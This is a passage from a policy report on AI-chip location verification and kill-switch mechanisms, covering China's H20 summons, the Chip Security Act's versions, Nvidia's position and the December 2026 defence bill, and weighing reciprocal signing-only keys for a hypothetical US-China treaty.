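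The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, two of which are about protecting data. A chip that sent its location to an American company could raise concerns under them even if nobody could switch it off. The examples in the Ministry of State Security's warning were also about collecting information.

However, China did not say it would reject every kind of location report. The regulator wanted to know whether Nvidia had installed a backdoor, a hidden means of access. Under a signing-only treaty, B would know what its chips reported and have agreed to it. B would also receive reports from A's chips, and nobody offered China such reports in 2025.

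The United States wanted location checks to find chips that had reached China illegally, but Nvidia was selling the H20 to China with American permission. Washington would have learned nothing new from a signed statement that an H20 was somewhere in China. A more precise location might have revealed that the chip was in a military laboratory, and China would have had good reason to keep that secret.

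A signing-only key therefore removes the threat of shutdown but does not address the complaint about information. To address it, the treaty would have to let B check everything its chips send, which Cankaya and colleagues' gateway is designed to allow.

### Security fears and Chinese chipmakers

China next discouraged its companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the previous few weeks. The guidance was strongest against using the chip for government or national security work, including by private companies. The report relied on anonymous sources.

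The emphasis on sensitive work is consistent with a real fear of backdoors, since a foreign government would gain most from tracking or disabling chips used for such work. But the notices also helped Chinese chipmakers, especially Huawei, by discouraging purchases from their American competitor. The Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips even before the summons.

American officials gave China another reason to avoid the H20, whether or not it contained a backdoor. Geopolitechs reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly described it as a "fourth-generation" chip that was not advanced, and said that selling it could slow Huawei's growth in China. Scepticism about the chip then rose sharply there.

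The Micron case is another reason to doubt that the summons was a judgement on chip keys. China had excluded that American supplier on security grounds two years before the dispute over location checks, and said its review protected critical infrastructure from vulnerable products. Chinese regulators put pressure on Nvidia in another way in September 2025, when they said a preliminary investigation had found that the company violated antimonopoly law by breaking conditions on its purchase of the network company Mellanox. Chan (2025) notes in *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says* that China and the United States were holding trade talks that week.

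The H20 case doesn't show how much China would give up to avoid a rival's keys. China gives up less by avoiding a chip that its officials already considered second-rate, while promoting a domestic industry, than it would by refusing a treaty that also restrains the United States. The case is better evidence that Chinese officials distinguish between what a chip does now and what its maker's government wants it to do.

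Buyers in China have shown less reluctance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, cites an estimate that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers with Nvidia chips were still being smuggled. Buyers of smuggled chips presumably think the computing power is worth any risk from American firmware. But a government has to consider losing all of its country's chips in a crisis, whereas a company that loses a few hundred smuggled chips can buy others.

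The smuggled chips would also be a problem for a treaty, because their owners have no reason to declare them.

### What the Chip Security Act first required

China's suspicion had some basis in a bill then before Congress. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on the most advanced chips before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The Secretary could also keep a record of each chip's location and current user.

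In a second stage, the Secretary would have to assess mechanisms that went beyond location within a year, including "workload verification methods" and ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary considered any of them appropriate, the department would have to require them on exported chips within another two years. Congress would receive a report but would not have to vote again.

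The United States could therefore have moved from location reports to disabling chips within three years by an administrative decision. This resembles the firmware updates described earlier, in which B accepts a reporting chip and later receives a lock. The phrase about modifying a chip's function covered only illicitly acquired chips, so it would not have applied to an H20 that China had bought legally. But the assessment could also cover "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use, and one of its stated purposes was to achieve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. Little in the text would have ruled out pressure on China in an unrelated dispute.

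As part of the assessment, the Secretary would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips or getting around the mechanisms on a large scale. That estimate would also be useful for a treaty, because the strength of any signed report depends on this cost. Petrie and Aarne found it hard to estimate.

The bill applied only to exported chips. Chips in American data centres would not have to report to anyone, least of all to China.

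### The clause about kill switches

Later versions of the Act are more cautious. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved one 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong post whose writer disclaims legal expertise, quotes the main requirement. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause on kill switches that was not in the Senate bill of May 2025.

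| | Senate bill, May 2025 | Later text, as Rehman and the Action Fund quote it |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Location verification on each exported chip | A reliable way to tell whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical measures that verify location | Several options, including location signals, audits at the site and certification by a US-based company |
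| Disabling | Commerce must study ways to modify illicitly acquired chips and may then require them | Nobody may read the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofence |

The Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Commerce Department could not use the Act to demand a lock, but the clause doesn't stop Nvidia from adding one voluntarily or another law from requiring one.

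*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a draft that prohibits features that could disable a chip "without due process". This would still leave room for disabling a chip after a legal procedure. If that procedure took place in A's courts under A's law, it would do little to reassure B.

The supporters' argument about the mechanism itself is sound. The travel-time check they describe would locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The program that answers the signal does not slow the chip or read its data, and the chip would keep working if someone moved it. The Action Fund says that companies could add the program through a software update and that prototypes already run on H100s. In this report's terms, the check is a signing-only scheme. Excluding geofencing matters because a geofence would add a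 lock to the location check, as in the region-locking proposal.

The argument leaves open what later updates might add. The bill's supporters reply that the software would be transparent and under the owner's control, but this would protect B only if B could also refuse new versions.

They also argue that companies would hold the location data and would notify the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This may reassure a cloud company in Malaysia, but it would mean less to China because the company holding the data is subject to American law. A circle with a radius of 80 km covers about 20,000 square kilometres, more than the municipality of Beijing, so a single check would reveal little about a particular building. Repeated checks could still show that a group of chips had moved to another province.

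The Act may not lead to keys. On-site audits and certification by companies need no cryptography, and data centres without an internet connection could use them. Rehman objects that the audits would be "periodic", which would give an operator time to move chips before the auditors came, and points out that nuclear inspections are random or come at very short notice. China would probably find an unannounced visit harder to accept than a signed message from a chip.

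### Nvidia's line between hardware and software

Nvidia publicly opposes remote disabling but does not rule out reporting. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argues that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them, because any such control would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

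Nvidia accepts monitoring and repair software if the user knows about it and consents. In its view, optional features under the user's control are not backdoors. The Action Fund quotes this remark in support of location checks, so Nvidia and the bill's supporters agree on more than their public dispute suggests.

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government introduced in 1993, as a warning. The government planned to keep keys that would let it read encrypted communications, but researchers then found serious flaws in the design. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a group that opposes the Chip Security Act, only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

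The Clipper chip is a relevant precedent for who holds the keys. It failed in a country whose own government would have held them, subject to that country's courts and elections. B would be giving an enforcement key to a rival without those protections. The comparison is inexact because the Clipper keys would have exposed what people said, while an enforcement key stops a machine from working.

Nvidia's distinction between hardware and software is less useful to B, because software can also restrict a chip, as Nvidia's own limiter on cryptocurrency mining did. B needs to know whether the software is really optional.

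Nvidia decided in November 2026 to require Fleet Intelligence at overseas neoclouds, so even reporting is now less optional. Huang called protecting US national security one of Nvidia's "core priorities" when he announced the change, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia is also creating a vice president post to oversee intelligence and national security work. These steps may satisfy Congress, but they make the company a less plausible neutral certifier for a treaty with China.

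### Public doubts and a private answer

Other American companies have resisted compulsory checks. On 3 March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, said it could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". In its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the association also warned that rushing such features into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

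Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the Act, later gave a different account of Nvidia's view. He told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that they could implement the bill's measures. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he remembered their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

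The account is believable, although it is second-hand and Foster wants the bill to pass. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and less than three weeks after Foster spoke, Nvidia announced that it would require many overseas customers to use its own location tool.

The association and Nvidia may also have been addressing different questions. A company can build a location check for customers who want to pass it, yet be unable to guarantee that the check would withstand a state trying to defeat it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that users could easily falsify locations that are self-reported or inferred from the network's layout. A treaty would need a guarantee that the check could withstand a state, and Foster's account does not provide one.

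The industry's concern about trust is more directly relevant to relations between rivals. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify locations, but argues that a government mandate would make it look as if Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. On this view, the same signed message becomes more threatening when a government requires it. Chipmakers have an obvious interest in making this argument, since they want to sell abroad with few conditions. But the H20 summons supports it, because China reacted to what American lawmakers and officials were proposing before any law had passed.

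### The defence bill

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His committee questioned Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang the same day, and members of both parties asked about smuggling (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

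Scott's approval was the last the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, congressional leaders expected to release the text of the defence bill within days.

The details could still change what the law permits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, by Representative Huizenga of Michigan, begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms, in consultation with the public and several departments. For B, the most important details would be whether the final text keeps the clause on kill switches and whether it revives the earlier provision on modifying how chips work.

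The package's main measure is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The US government still allows some sales of the older H200 case by case.

Beijing had already denounced the plan to add three chip measures to the defence bill in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the plan as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry. This time Beijing objected to the effect on supply chains, whereas in 2025 the regulator had spoken of backdoors. The package combines location checks with sales bans, so China's reaction is weak evidence of whether it would accept the checks alone.

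### From American controls to reciprocal keys

These disputes all concern controls that the United States would impose on chips it sells. Under them, China would gain no information about American chips and no promise that American developers would stay below a training limit. China could reject such controls and still accept similar reports under a treaty, just as a country might refuse foreign inspectors at its missile bases unless it could send its own.

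Reciprocity would help more with signing-only keys than with enforcement keys. If both states received signed reports, China would get something in exchange for the information it gave up. Holding an enforcement key would let China threaten American chips, but its own chips would still be at risk if the United States held one too. A state that fears remote shutdown may not be reassured by the ability to shut down its rival's chips, especially if it doubts that its key would work on chips its rival had made.

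American support for location checks is also a poor guide to what the United States would accept at home. The members of Congress who voted 42 to 0 were voting to check other countries' chips. They would face a different question if Chinese officials received reports from data centres in Virginia, or if an American chip needed a Chinese signature to start. The Ministry of State Security's warning about foreign hardware would then apply to the United States.

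The sales ban could make that question arise sooner. If China can buy fewer American chips, it will have to rely more on chips that Chinese companies design, certify and supply with firmware. The United States could not shut those chips down through Nvidia's firmware. But it also could not use Nvidia's certificates to tell a genuine Chinese chip from a program imitating one, so it would need inspectors in Chinese factories or recording devices outside the chips.
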